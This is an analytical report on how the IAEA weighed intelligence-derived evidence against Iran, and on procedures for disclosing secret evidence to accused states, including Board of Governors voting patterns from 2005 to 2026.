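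The most disputed site was Parchin, a military complex where Iran had allegedly installed a large steel chamber for explosive tests in 2000. After the Agency asked for access in February 2012, satellite images showed Iran covering the main building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, and scraping the ground around it. When Amano, ElBaradei's successor, entered the building in September 2015, the chamber was not there. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for explosives, but samples contained no trace of such chemicals. New satellite images supported earlier indications that a large cylindrical object had been there in 2000.

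Truthout's *IAEA's Final Report on Iran Nuclear Program Defends Discredited Parchin Cylinder Claims* accused the IAEA of reaffirming old conclusions even where it had to retreat from the claims behind them. The evidence at Parchin undermined Iran's explanation. It did not establish what the cylinder was for, in large part because of Iran's building work at the site, which the IAEA said had "seriously undermined" verification.

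The Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. Some activities continued afterwards, including computer modelling of a nuclear device up to 2009, but the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. Inspectors found no credible sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material. The Board then closed its consideration of the matter without finding that the accusations were false, although Iran has sometimes implied since that it did.

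### The archive Israel took from Tehran

On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran's Shorabad district and spent more than six hours cutting open safes. They left with 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs holding about another 55,000 files, according to FDD's *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019). Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced the raid that April.

American and British intelligence officials said the papers were genuine. The papers indicated that by 2003 Iran had a weapon design, plans for five warheads, and "deception folders" recording what Iranian officials had told inspectors, so that they could keep their accounts consistent. Scholars at Harvard's Belfer Center concluded in 2019 that Iran's programme had been more advanced than the Agency had believed and that the Agency's 2015 assessment was incorrect.

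If the archive is authentic, it confirms the main allegation in the earlier files. But everyone who vouched for it in public was an adversary of Iran or an outside scholar relying on what Israel had released. Israeli officials estimated that they had taken only 20 to 50 per cent of the collection, and they could not show what was in the rest. Iran presumably could, but it denied that the papers were real.

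The Agency reacted cautiously, and on 1 May 2018 its spokesperson only restated the 2015 assessment (IAEA, 2018). FDD, which wanted a much tougher policy towards Iran, accused the Agency's leaders of avoiding evidence that could endanger the nuclear deal. Iran later accused the Secretariat of accepting Israeli documents too readily. Neither accusation disproves the other, but the Agency's delay makes it harder to argue that inspectors acted whenever Israel asked.

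### Iran's refusal of March 2020

In 2019 the Agency asked Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places, and in early 2020 it asked to visit two of them. Iran refused. In its *Communication dated 4 March 2020 received from the Permanent Mission* (2020), which the Agency circulated as INFCIRC/933, Iran said that "fabricated information" from intelligence services could not entitle inspectors to make such requests or oblige Iran to consider them.

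This time Iran had received copies. The note refers to "copies of papers presented to Iran by the Agency" and says Israel claimed to have obtained them in a secret operation. Iran had therefore moved from objecting that it could not examine the evidence to questioning where it came from.

Iran also objected on legal grounds. The additional protocol, which it was then applying provisionally, requires the Agency to give reasons for certain requests for access, and Iran said unauthenticated papers were not a credible reason. It feared that answering would set a bad precedent, and it pointed out that it already received 22 per cent of the Agency's inspections worldwide.

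The worry about precedent is reasonable, because if any document were enough to justify a visit, a hostile government could send inspectors from one military site to the next. But Iran was demanding proof before a visit, when a visit was the most direct way to find out whether the documents were true. The 22 per cent figure mattered less, since even daily inspections of declared plants could not settle what had happened at undeclared ones. The IAEA (2020) answered in June that all its information on Iran went through an "extensive and rigorous corroboration process", though only the Secretariat could check this.

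### Uranium at undeclared sites

Iran gave way later in 2020 and let inspectors into Varamin and Marivan. They had already visited Turquzabad, a depot in Tehran that Netanyahu had identified in a 2018 speech. They found uranium particles from human activity at all three sites, according to the IAEA (2025). They could not usefully take samples at a fourth, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had cleared it thoroughly in 2003 and 2004.

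In May 2025 the Agency brought its conclusions together in a report to the Board. It found that three of the sites had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) summarise the report in detail in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, although they are long-standing critics of Iran and argued for sending the case to the Security Council. Iran gave its own account in a *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The table compares Iran's account with the Agency's.

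| Site | The Agency's conclusion | Uranium particles | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Iran made neutron sources from uranium metal in 2003 | No sampling possible | The city took over the land to build a road |
| Marivan | Iran tested full-scale explosive systems for a bomb in 2003 | Found in 2020 | A former mine, where workers disposed of old munitions |
| Varamin | A pilot plant converted uranium until 2003 | Found in 2020 | A sodium sulphate works, later perhaps sabotaged |
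| Turquzabad | Iran stored material and equipment there from 2009 to 2018 | Found in 2019 | A depot for scrap and goods, which saboteurs contaminated |

Sabotage is a conceivable explanation, since Iran's nuclear sites and scientists have been attacked. But the saboteurs would have had to contaminate more than one place before an inspection, and sabotage would not explain the containers that satellite images show moving in and out of Turquzabad between 2010 and 2018. Iran was still promising supporting documents in June 2025, about six years after inspectors had sampled the site.

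The uranium particles raised a safeguards problem because Iran had declared no uranium at these sites, but they cannot show that anyone used uranium in a neutron source. The Agency relied more on documents and photographs for its claims about weapons work. Iran said the photographs of neutron detectors at Marivan came from Israel and were probably not authentic.

Iran also argued that the Agency was reopening questions the Board had closed in 2015. That year inspectors had judged that any missing uranium metal fell within the margin of error of their measurements. By 2025 they thought that about 10 kilograms of undeclared metal had come from experiments at a Tehran laboratory, and that some of it had gone into the neutron sources. The Agency had new information and samples by then, and Iran was still required to declare its material after the Board closed the agenda item.

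### Sound evidence and fair procedure

The broad accusation was sound. Iran had organised research relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and it had kept uranium at places it did not declare. Inspectors could support this from their own samples and visits, and from what Iran had conceded. The accusation would probably stand even if some of the original files were forged.

That does not make every file genuine. Nobody has publicly established who wrote the notes on the Kimia Maadan letter, and parts of the warhead account still depend on documents that only the Secretariat and governments hostile to Iran have been able to examine closely. A collection judged "overall, credible" can still include bad documents, and Iran and the Board cannot tell from that phrase which ones the inspectors doubted.

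The 2008 procedure was unfair to Iran in an important respect, because inspectors asked it to rebut documents it could not keep and a link between projects that it had not seen. The governments that had supplied the files were mainly at fault, since ElBaradei had asked them to relent. The inspectors were responsible for not telling the Board that security markings were missing, although doing so would not have endangered any source.

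By 2020 Iran did have copies of the documents, but it still would not answer. In 2025 it revived its complaint in a narrower form. The Permanent Mission of Iran said that the Agency had first raised the uranium metal, the neutron sources and some equipment at Varamin in its report, without discussing them with Iran or providing documents. Three months earlier, the Agency had said that it had given Iran detailed information to support its questions. Both statements could be true, because the Agency was describing the questions it asked in 2019 and Iran was describing new claims. If so, the Agency should have put those claims to Iran before drawing conclusions from them.

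Answering fully would also have been risky for Iran. To prove that a redesigned missile was meant for ordinary explosives, Iran might have had to show the design to an organisation that received intelligence from its enemies. In 2015 Iran refused to discuss some of its explosives modelling because the work had conventional military uses. ElBaradei had said in 2008 that the two sides could find ways to protect such secrets. Iran could in any case have said which names, dates and meetings were false without revealing how its missiles worked.

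Governments that supply intelligence have their own reason to be wary of showing it to Iran. According to Albright and colleagues, the Agency reported in 2025 that Iran had obtained confidential Agency documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. A copy that shows who had access to the original could endanger a source who is still in Iran. This risk justifies withholding some pages or blacking out details, but it is a poor reason to withhold everything.

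## Deciding how much evidence the accused state may see

Iran demanded copies of the documents on its alleged warhead research, but its agreements with the IAEA entitled it to an explanation and a chance to reply, not to the evidence itself. Courts and the UN's sanctions system have also had to act on secret evidence, and their experience suggests how much more an inspectorate could offer an accused state.

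### What safeguards agreements promise

A state with a full right to examine the evidence would learn the allegation in enough detail to answer it, including the building, the material and the years. Its experts could study the documents or measurements and test whether they were genuine. The state could reply before anyone reached a conclusion. If the informant insisted on withholding something from the state, an independent person would examine it and judge whether the reason was good.

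Comprehensive safeguards agreements let an accused state respond but set few rules on what evidence it may see. The Agency must tell a state the results of its inspections and its conclusions from them. The state may ask the Board to consider any question about the agreement and may join the discussion. Before reporting that the Agency cannot rule out diversion, the Board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board. A state can take most other disputes to an arbitral tribunal, but not a dispute over that finding, so nobody outside the Board reviews the evidence behind it.

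The *1998 Protocol Additional to the Safeguards Agreement* (1998), which covers the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states, is more exact about reasons. It requires written notice of a visit, usually at least 24 hours ahead, that must "specify the reasons for access". If inspectors find a question or an inconsistency, they must let the state clear it up before they ask to visit, unless the delay would defeat the visit's purpose. They also "shall not draw any conclusions" about it until the state has had that chance.

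Inspectors can meet the requirement to give a reason for access without showing any evidence. They could simply write that they had information about uranium work at a named workshop and wanted to take samples there. The rule that the Agency must give a state a chance to respond before drawing conclusions is more useful to an accused state. Iran could have invoked it in 2025, when it complained that the Agency had put new claims in a report without raising them first, but Iran had stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021.

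Governments also know little about how the Secretariat weighs the information it receives. Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues describe the process in *IAEA Safeguards*. A group of staff evaluates everything known about one country, a director approves its findings, and an internal committee then makes recommendations to the Director General. According to Hibbs and colleagues, the Agency's published documents do not explain in detail how these groups avoid error and bias. They want the Secretariat to describe how it corroborates information from third parties, and they argue that it can because the procedures are not especially sensitive. This would help other governments judge the staff's methods, but it would tell an accused state nothing about its own case.

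### Clarification under the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties

Under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the test-ban treaty, a government that suspects another can demand an explanation without asking for an inspection. It can write to the other state directly or go through the treaty's Executive Council. The two routes differ mainly in speed and in how much evidence the two sides share.

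| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 10 days | 48 hours |
| If the answer is inadequate | Further questions, a possible group of experts, then a special Council session | Further questions, then a Council meeting |
| What the accuser must supply with an inspection request | "All appropriate information" behind the concern | "All data upon which the request is based" |
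| Monitoring data open to every party | No comparable network | Raw and processed data from the international network |

Neither treaty obliges the accuser to attach evidence to a request for clarification. That duty begins only when it asks for an inspection.

An accused state is still better placed under the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), which gives it the same access as its accuser to everything the international stations record. The treaty's protocol, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, also provides for free expert help in identifying the source of a particular event. A country with no seismologists of its own could therefore contest a claim about a tremor on its territory.

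The protections continue during an inspection. No citizen of the accusing or the inspected state may serve on the team. The inspected state sees the draft report and has 48 hours to comment, and the head of the organisation must attach those comments to the final version. These rules are also untested. Open Nuclear Network (2024) found that the clarification procedure had received far less attention than the monitoring network or on-site inspections.

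Both sides used the chemical procedure in the dispute over the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Germany said in 2020 that he had been poisoned with Novichok, a nerve agent. That September, Russia invoked the convention to demand the results of Germany's analyses along with "biomaterials, and other clinical samples", according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*. A year later, 45 Western countries put questions to Russia, which also had 10 days to answer, Hennop (2021) reported.

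Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden accused Russia of killing him with epibatidine, a frog toxin. Laboratories had found it in samples smuggled abroad, according to Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026). The five governments requested clarification through the OPCW's Council on 5 March 2026. Russia's reply, reproduced in the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026), is dated 13 March, within the deadline. France wrote again on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (dated 4 May 2026)* (2026).

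The letters did not settle the dispute. Korczynski (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany*, dismissed the Russian suggestion that Western secret services had poisoned Navalny as "obvious nonsense". The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* called on Russia to answer "comprehensively". According to the state news agency TASS, Russia complained of accusations based on "allegedly classified information". The Russian news site Lenta.ru reported that on 25 November Russia's deputy representative, Azar Dzhioev, still said the accusers had no convincing evidence.

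Russia had custody of Navalny when he died, so it holds records that could support or undermine its denial, and it can release them without seeing European laboratory files. But its request for the test results was not unreasonable in itself. The accusers could release much of the chemistry without naming whoever carried the samples out. The route the samples took is harder to disclose, but Russia would need that information most if it wanted to argue that somebody had tampered with them.

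### Why informants hold evidence back

A state that is told only that it "did weapons-related work" can do little except deny the charge. If it knows the site and the date, it can produce the logbook and let inspectors question the staff. If it also has the document behind the charge, it may be able to show that the person who supposedly signed it had left the job by then.

Informants worry most that disclosure will expose their sources. A report of a meeting that four people attended gives the accused state four suspects, even if the informant blacks out every name. The source remains in danger for as long as the state can reach them.

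Evidence about weapons can also teach people to build them. In 2006 the United States posted captured Iraqi documents on a public website, then took it down after experts warned that some of the documents explained how to build a nuclear bomb. The UN had been more careful in December 2002, when Iraq handed over a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The Security Council's five permanent members, all nuclear powers, received the whole text, while the ten elected members received a version without the sensitive technical passages. This protected the designs, but it also gave the most complete text to the governments with the most intelligence of their own.

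Early disclosure may also help a violator remove evidence. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* reports that the chemist Marc-Michael Blum doubted an inspection in the case would find much, because an ordinary laboratory could have made the toxin and staff could easily remove the traces before inspectors came. This is a good reason to delay disclosure until inspectors have taken their samples. After that, telling the state which building they suspected gives away very little.

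An informant that wants to withhold evidence should therefore have to say which of these dangers it fears. Each one justifies withholding only part of a file, and the risk of a clean-up justifies withholding it only temporarily.

### Kadi and the EU courts

In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with Al-Qaida, and the EU froze his assets. Nobody told him why. In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze because he had been unable to defend himself and judges had nothing to review. It left the freeze in force for up to three months so the EU could correct the procedure. The European Commission obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, read his comments and listed him again. He sued again and won in 2010. The Court of Justice upheld that result in July 2013.

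Under the 2013 judgment, the authority must give the person its reasons and consider the reply. If the person goes to court, the authority must show that at least one reason is well founded. It may ask to keep evidence secret, but the judges decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it isn't, they rule on the disclosed evidence alone. Otherwise, they look for a substitute, such as a summary, and consider how far the secrecy stopped the person from answering. The Court found one of the reasons against Kadi too vague to answer. The others were specific enough, but the EU had no evidence to support them because it had received only the summary.

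Britain and the EU's institutions had objected that such close review would let European judges second-guess the Security Council. Defenders of Kadi's rights could complain that the review came much too late, since the UN had already removed him from its list in October 2012, after 11 years. An inspectorate that has seen an informant's conclusions but not its files would face a similar difficulty to the EU's. It could pass the summary to the accused state and listen to the reply, but it would have no way of deciding who is right.

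### The UN Ombudsperson

The Security Council created an Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida list in December 2009, partly because of the first Kadi judgment. After a listed person submits a petition, the Ombudsperson spends about four months gathering information from governments, some of which have agreed to share classified files. The Ombudsperson then spends about two months in dialogue with the petitioner, presenting the case as fully as confidentiality allows and testing the answers.

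The Ombudsperson then reports to the sanctions committee on whether there is still a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless every committee member agrees to keep the person listed or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. Most petitions that have completed the process, including Kadi's, have ended in removal.

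That success rate suggests that many listings rested on thin or outdated information, although people with strong cases may also have been more likely to apply. Critics object that the Ombudsperson cannot force a government to hand over its files and that petitioners do not see the full report. Governments also still make the final decision. The Court of Justice held in 2013 that the procedure still did not provide effective judicial protection.

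The Ombudsperson's procedure gives informants a reason to cooperate. A government that withholds its file may lose the listing it wanted, because the Ombudsperson may find no credible basis for it. IAEA informants face no such pressure when the Secretariat can call a collection credible based on papers that the accused state has not seen.

### Special advocates

Britain introduced special advocates in 1997 for deportation cases involving national security. The government divides its evidence into an open part and a closed part. The person facing deportation and their own lawyers see only the open part, while a special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, sees both. The advocate can talk freely to the person until receiving the closed material, but afterwards needs the court's permission. In a closed hearing, the advocate argues for more disclosure and challenges whatever stays secret.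 The government can refuse an order to disclose evidence, but it must then stop relying on that evidence.

In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that using secret evidence against someone represented by a special advocate was fair only if the person knew enough to give the advocate useful instructions. Someone told where and when they had allegedly attended a training camp could offer an alibi without learning who had informed on them, but someone who heard only a general accusation could not. After Britain's highest court applied the ruling to restrictions on terrorism suspects, the government lifted some of them rather than disclose more evidence.

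Special advocates can catch mistakes that nobody else can see. In 2006 one noticed that the government had made contradictory claims about the same forged passport in two cases, but only because the advocate happened to be working on both. Advocates have also been among the system's strongest critics. In 2011 more than 50 of them told the government that closed hearings were inherently unfair, because they could not ask the person they represented about the secret evidence and had little practical chance of calling witnesses to rebut it.

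An inspectorate would find this system hard to copy. The advocate would need clearance from the informant and the trust of the accused state, and Iran is unlikely to trust anyone whom Washington or Israel has cleared. Both sides would be more likely to accept a standing reviewer, modelled on the Ombudsperson, if the Board made the appointment before any case arose.

### Five ways to show the evidence

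The table ranks the options by how much the accused state gains for the risk the informant takes.

| Rank | Option | What the accused state can test | What the informant risks | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Redacted copies | Format, wording, names and dates, using its own experts | Clues that survive the redaction | The accused says the hidden passages would clear it |
| 2 | Examination by an agreed neutral expert | Whether files are genuine, but only through the expert | A leak by the expert | The sides cannot agree on an expert, or one rejects the result |
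| 3 | A specific summary | Places, dates and activities, against its own records | Little, unless very few people knew the facts | The accused gives vague denials and blames the summary |
| 4 | Viewing without copies | Whatever its officials can remember or write down | Nearly as much as with redacted copies | The sides argue about what officials saw |
| 5 | Full disclosure | Everything | Sources, methods and weapons designs | Informants stop sending tips, and outsiders may not notice |

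Redacted copies come first because they let a state's archivists and engineers examine the document itself. They suit letters and purchase records best, but a missile drawing may have nothing left to test once the sensitive parts are removed.

A neutral expert is most useful for examining electronic files, as a dispute in South America showed. In March 2008 Colombia seized computers from a guerrilla camp in Ecuador and said the files on them implicated Venezuela's government. It asked Interpol, the international police organisation, to examine the computers. Interpol used specialists from Singapore and Australia who could not read Spanish, so that the contents would not influence them. They found no sign that anyone had created, altered or deleted user files after the seizure, although Colombian officers had not followed accepted practice when they first opened the machines. Interpol did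 not judge whether the contents of the files were true. Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, ridiculed Interpol's report.

Interpol answered one important charge by examining the files, without publishing them. But Venezuela had never agreed to Interpol's role, which shows why both sides should choose the expert beforehand. The IAEA could have sought a similar examination of the electronic files on Iran, with a report that covered the missing security markings and listed the documents the expert could not authenticate.

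A summary is preferable to letting officials view the original because it can be nearly as useful and is much safer. Officials who spend an hour with a document can remember its contents, which exposes the source, but they cannot have the document tested in a laboratory. Viewing makes sense mainly for photographs and videos, which an official can describe to colleagues and compare with a real building. Full disclosure would be reckless as a general rule, but it suits commercial satellite images and the inspectorate's own measurements.

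These options work best together. An inspectorate could give the accused state a specific summary in every case, add redacted copies of the evidence unless the informant showed that releasing them would create a particular danger, and send whatever it withheld to an expert.

### Basing findings only on evidence the accused can see

Many who want inspectors to use intelligence cautiously would let a tip start an inquiry but not settle it. A stricter rule would let a finding rest only on evidence that the inspectorate can show the accused state. Unlike Russia's open-defence rule, it would not require a debate in front of every government. It would keep a forged document from deciding a case merely because nobody could examine it.

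North Korea's 1993 case fits the rule well. That February, Blix showed the Board American satellite photographs of two sites where North Korea seemed to be hiding nuclear waste. But the Agency also had its own measurements, which did not match what North Korea had declared about its plutonium, and North Korea refused to let inspectors into the two sites. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance in April. Inspectors could have shown North Korea all the evidence needed for that finding. The 2011 finding on Syria would also have met the rule, because inspectors found uranium in their own samples.

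In Iran's 2025 case, the uranium particles at three undeclared sites would have supported a finding under the rule. The claim that Iran made neutron sources at Lavisan-Shian relied heavily on documentary evidence, so the Agency would have reported it as unresolved unless it could show Iran the documents that supported it. The Board could still have found Iran in breach over the undeclared uranium.

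One objection is that a state could escape by destroying the evidence and shutting inspectors out. Safeguards agreements partly address this by allowing the Board to find that the Agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. The Board used that wording about North Korea. Such a finding does not require secret evidence, since the state knows which requests it refused. It is weaker than a finding that the state built a bomb, but the Board can still report it to the Security Council.

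A state that gives inspectors full access after thoroughly removing the evidence would be harder to catch. Inspectors might then have a convincing secret report but nothing they could show. The rule would make them leave the case open, even though the state would sometimes be guilty. That is a real drawback, but inspectors could keep looking, and the informant could still agree to disclosure if it thought the case important enough.

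The rule should apply only to evidence against the accused. Inspectors should consider a secret document that casts doubt on an allegation even if they cannot show it to anyone, and they should tell the Board that their evidence conflicts. Otherwise an informant could mark the pages that help the accused as secret and release only the damaging ones.

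## Voting on a finding of non-compliance

NAM members usually hold about 15 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board. A member that thought Western intelligence had corrupted a case could vote against finding the accused state in non-compliance.

Governors used to avoid voting. According to Rediff's *India votes to refer Iran to UNSC* (2005), the Board had voted only twice in the previous two decades, both times on North Korea. It has since voted on Iran 14 times. Most vote tallies come from diplomats, because the governors meet behind closed doors and, as Naharnet noted of the 2011 vote on Syria, the Agency does not officially publish the result.

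### The votes from 2005 to 2026

| Date and subject | For | Against | Abstaining | How NAM members voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005, Iran: non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | 5 for, 1 against, 8 abstaining |
| February 2006, Iran: report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | 8 for, 3 against, 5 abstaining |
| November 2009, Iran: secret enrichment plant | 25 | 3 | 6 | 3 against, 4 abstaining, others for |
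| June 2011, Syria: non-compliance and report to the Council | 17 | 6 | 11 | At least 3 for, 4 against, at least 4 abstaining |
| November 2011, Iran | 32 | 2 | 1 | 2 against, 1 abstaining, all others for |
| September 2012, Iran | 31 | 1 | 3 | 1 against, 3 abstaining, all others for |
| June 2020, Iran | 25 | 2 | 7 | None against, at least 3 abstaining |
| June 2022, Iran | 30 | 2 | 3 | 3 abstaining, all others for |
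| November 2022, Iran | 26 | 2 | 5 | None against |
| June 2024, Iran | 20 | 2 | 12 | None against |
| November 2024, Iran | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 against |
| June 2025, Iran: non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | 3 for, 1 against, 9 abstaining |
| November 2025, Iran | 19 | 3 | 12 | At least 2 for, 1 against |
| June 2026, Iran | 21 | 3 | 10 | At least 4 for, 1 against |
| September 2026, Iran: report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | At least 6 for, 1 against |

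Some totals fall short of 35 because members were absent or had lost their vote over unpaid dues. Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005) and *IAEA* (2006) list how each member voted in those years, and *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) does the same for June 2025. For the last three votes, the minimum number of NAM yes votes is calculated from the membership list that the IAEA (2025) published. Apart from Russia and China, which voted no, only 17 members of that Board were outside NAM, so any yes votes beyond 17 must have come from NAM members.

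NAM members have cast 15 votes against resolutions on Iran in 21 years, ten of them by Cuba, Venezuela and Niger. In 2006 and 2009 every government that voted no belonged to NAM, while Russia and China voted yes. Since 2020 Russia and China have voted no each time, and at most one NAM member has joined them. That member was first Burkina Faso and later Niger, whose military governments have both moved closer to Moscow.

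The Board's November 2011 vote is the most direct test of the charge about intelligence. Ten days earlier, the Agency had issued its annex on Iran's alleged warhead research, which drew heavily on material from other governments. Cuba and Ecuador voted against the resolution and Indonesia abstained, but every other NAM member on the Board supported it. The text was fairly easy to support because Russia and China had helped negotiate it and it expressed concern without finding a new breach. Even so, governments that regarded the annex as a Western fabrication would have had good reason to abstain.

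Syria's case divided the Movement more. It began with an American tip that came after Israel had bombed the building in question. Ecuador, Pakistan, Venezuela and Azerbaijan, which joined NAM that year, voted against the finding. India, South Africa, Chile and Peru abstained. Singapore, Cameroon and the United Arab Emirates voted in favour, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011). Abstentions do not count towards the Board's majority, so a government that abstains makes a gesture without blocking the resolution. But if all 11 abstainers had voted no on Syria, the resolution would have failed on a tie. The abstainers could not have changed the result of any other vote in the table.

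NAM support for the resolutions on Iran shrank sharply after June 2022, when India, Pakistan and Libya were the only NAM members that did not vote in favor. In June 2025, only three of the 13 NAM members able to vote, Ecuador, Morocco and Colombia, voted to find Iran in non-compliance. Support then partly recovered, with yes votes rising from 19 in November 2025 to 23 in September 2026 and abstentions falling from 12 to 8, although the Board had the same 35 members. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran again between those two votes, which might have been expected to win it sympathy. Two NAM members, Chile and Peru, cosponsored the September resolution.

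### Why governments abstain

Both supporters and opponents of resolutions against Iran have cited abstentions as evidence for their side. After the 2005 vote, an American official quoted in Scoop's *US Welcomes Atomic Energy Agency Vote on Iran* (2005) said Iran was isolated because only Venezuela had voted with it, while countries it had relied on, such as South Africa, abstained. After the June 2025 vote, Russia's envoy Mikhail Ulyanov used the 11 abstentions to argue that the resolution lacked "wide and convincing support", according to TASS's *IAEA Board of Governors passes anti-Iranian revolution*. bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) reports a similar argument from Iran's foreign ministry spokesperson, who said in September 2026 that about a third of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support. That figure is correct, but it combines three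 governments that defended Iran with eight that declined to do so.

The Board's membership changes every year, which makes comparisons over time risky. Ten members left within days of the September 2005 vote, and their replacements included Belarus, Cuba and Syria. The yes votes rose from 22 in September to 27 the following February, although Dawn's *EU-US camp shrinks at IAEA*, a Reuters report, had said the turnover reduced the number of states likely to vote for sending Iran's case to the Security Council. Five supporters had left the Board and five new members voted yes, so the turnover had no net effect on support. The whole increase came from Russia, China, Brazil, Sri Lanka and Yemen, which had abstained in September and voted yes in February.

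India, which has held a seat throughout, also changed its position. It voted for the resolutions of 2005, 2006 and 2009 but abstained in 2020, 2022 and June 2025.

India's 2005 vote shows that a state can vote for a finding of non-compliance without agreeing with it. In the Embassy of India's *Explanation of Vote on Draft Resolution on the Iran Nuclear Issue* (2005), the government said that finding Iran non-compliant was "not justified". It explained that it had voted for the resolution containing that finding because the text allowed more time for diplomacy and avoided an immediate referral to the Security Council, as India had wanted. In February 2006, India voted for the referral.

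Many people suspected that India had another reason for its vote. Washington had promised it civilian nuclear technology that July, and observers cited in Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran feels the heat* thought the vote reflected the new relationship. An opinion piece in Outlook India alleged that the White House had threatened not to ask Congress for the change in law that the deal needed. Even if that allegation is wrong, India plainly had a lot to lose by voting no. The United Arab Emirates was in a similar position in 2011, when it was setting up a nuclear power programme in close cooperation with some of the governments that drafted the Syria resolution. Support from governments in this position is therefore weak evidence that they trusted the intelligence.

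Pressure could also turn a no into an abstention, so some abstainers may agree with Iran more than they dare to admit. But some of them did vote no on another proposal the same day, 27 November 2009, when the Board approved a Russian plan for a reserve of reactor fuel that states could draw on if their suppliers cut them off. Eight developing countries opposed the plan, including Egypt, Pakistan and South Africa, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves Russian fuel bank proposal* (2009). All three abstained on Iran. Many developing countries feared that such schemes would lead to pressure on them to give up making their own fuel. These three governments were willing to vote against most of the Board when they thought their own rights were at stake.

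Governments may also abstain because they dislike the timing. They could believe everything in the inspectors' reports and still think a vote would do more harm than good. The Jerusalem Post's *Divided IAEA sends Syria to UN Security Council* reported that some non-Western members argued that whatever had happened at Dair Alzour was in the past and no longer a threat. In June 2025, Iran and the United States were about to hold a sixth round of talks. A year later, a Reuters report in Al-Monitor, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks, diplomats say* (2026), warned that another resolution could complicate their negotiations.

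The figures slightly understate open opposition because Venezuela, one of Iran's most reliable defenders, could not vote in June 2025 or June 2026. One more no vote each time would not change the pattern.

### What the Movement says together

NAM's joint statements are milder than a bloc hostile to the inspectors would probably produce, partly because its members disagree about Iran. In 2008 Iran hosted a meeting of NAM's foreign ministers. According to the Taipei Times, American officials later showed reporters two versions of a statement that they said had come from unnamed members. Iran's draft affirmed its right to a nuclear fuel cycle, called the sanctions political and denied that the Security Council had any legal basis for acting. The later version left out those passages. The officials wanted to embarrass Iran and would not say who had objected, so their account should be treated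 with some caution. But it fits the Board's record, because eight NAM members had voted two years earlier to send the case to the Council.

Four years after that meeting, Iran chaired the Movement and read out the Movement's statement on the Iranian case, in which it praised the Secretariat's impartiality. The Board censured Iran that month. Cuba voted no and Egypt, Tunisia and Ecuador abstained, but all the other NAM members on the Board voted yes.

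Diplomats also say different things at different moments. According to a leaked American cable from 2009 (WikiLeaks, *09UNVIEVIENNA544*), India and Egypt were more helpful when they explained their votes than they had been in the debate. NAM's public praise might likewise hide private doubts. A Carnegie Endowment research paper warned in June 2011 that many NAM members no longer trusted the Secretariat on verification. If so, most of the NAM members on the Board overcame their distrust by November, when they voted for the resolution on Iran.

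Harsher statements come from a much smaller group. Before the June 2024 vote, Iran issued one with Belarus, China, Nicaragua, Russia, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. They called the draft a bad precedent for safeguards and accused its sponsors of trying to micromanage matters that Iran and the Secretariat could settle between them, according to the text in USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024). The same countries, with Cuba in place of Syria, issued another statement in November 2025, according to The Caspian Post's *Iran and Seven Other Countries Release Joint Statement at IAEA* (2025). Each time, six of the eight countries belonged to NAM, about one-twentieth of its membership.

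By June 2026 the joint statement had only three signatories, China, Iran and Russia. Iran Watch's *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation* (2026) reproduces the text. The three countries called the Director General's reporting on the restored UN sanctions resolutions "politically driven", but they also cited his report in their defence, pointing out that he had not recommended any action by the Board. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the same countries condemned the September resolution, saying it had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter.

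NAM's own statements in 2026 opposed attacks on Iran but did not criticize the Agency's conduct. The Movement expressed deep concern about threats to use force against Iran and welcomed Iran's talks with the United States in a statement apparently from early in the year, published in Iran News' *Non-Aligned Movement underlines need for dialogue and de-escalation in ME*. That statement did not mention the IAEA. In April, at the NPT conference, the Movement condemned attacks on nuclear facilities and again declared full confidence in the Agency's impartiality.

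Members are readier to support Iran when doing so has few consequences for them. Less than a week after the September referral, Iran won a seat on the committee that helps run the IAEA's General Conference, despite American efforts to prevent it, according to Iran's mission in Vienna, quoted in Press TV's *Iran wins IAEA General Committee seat as US bid to block* (2026). In the spring, NAM had nominated Iran for a largely ceremonial post at the NPT conference. Supporting Iran for such posts does not commit a government to Iran's view of the evidence.

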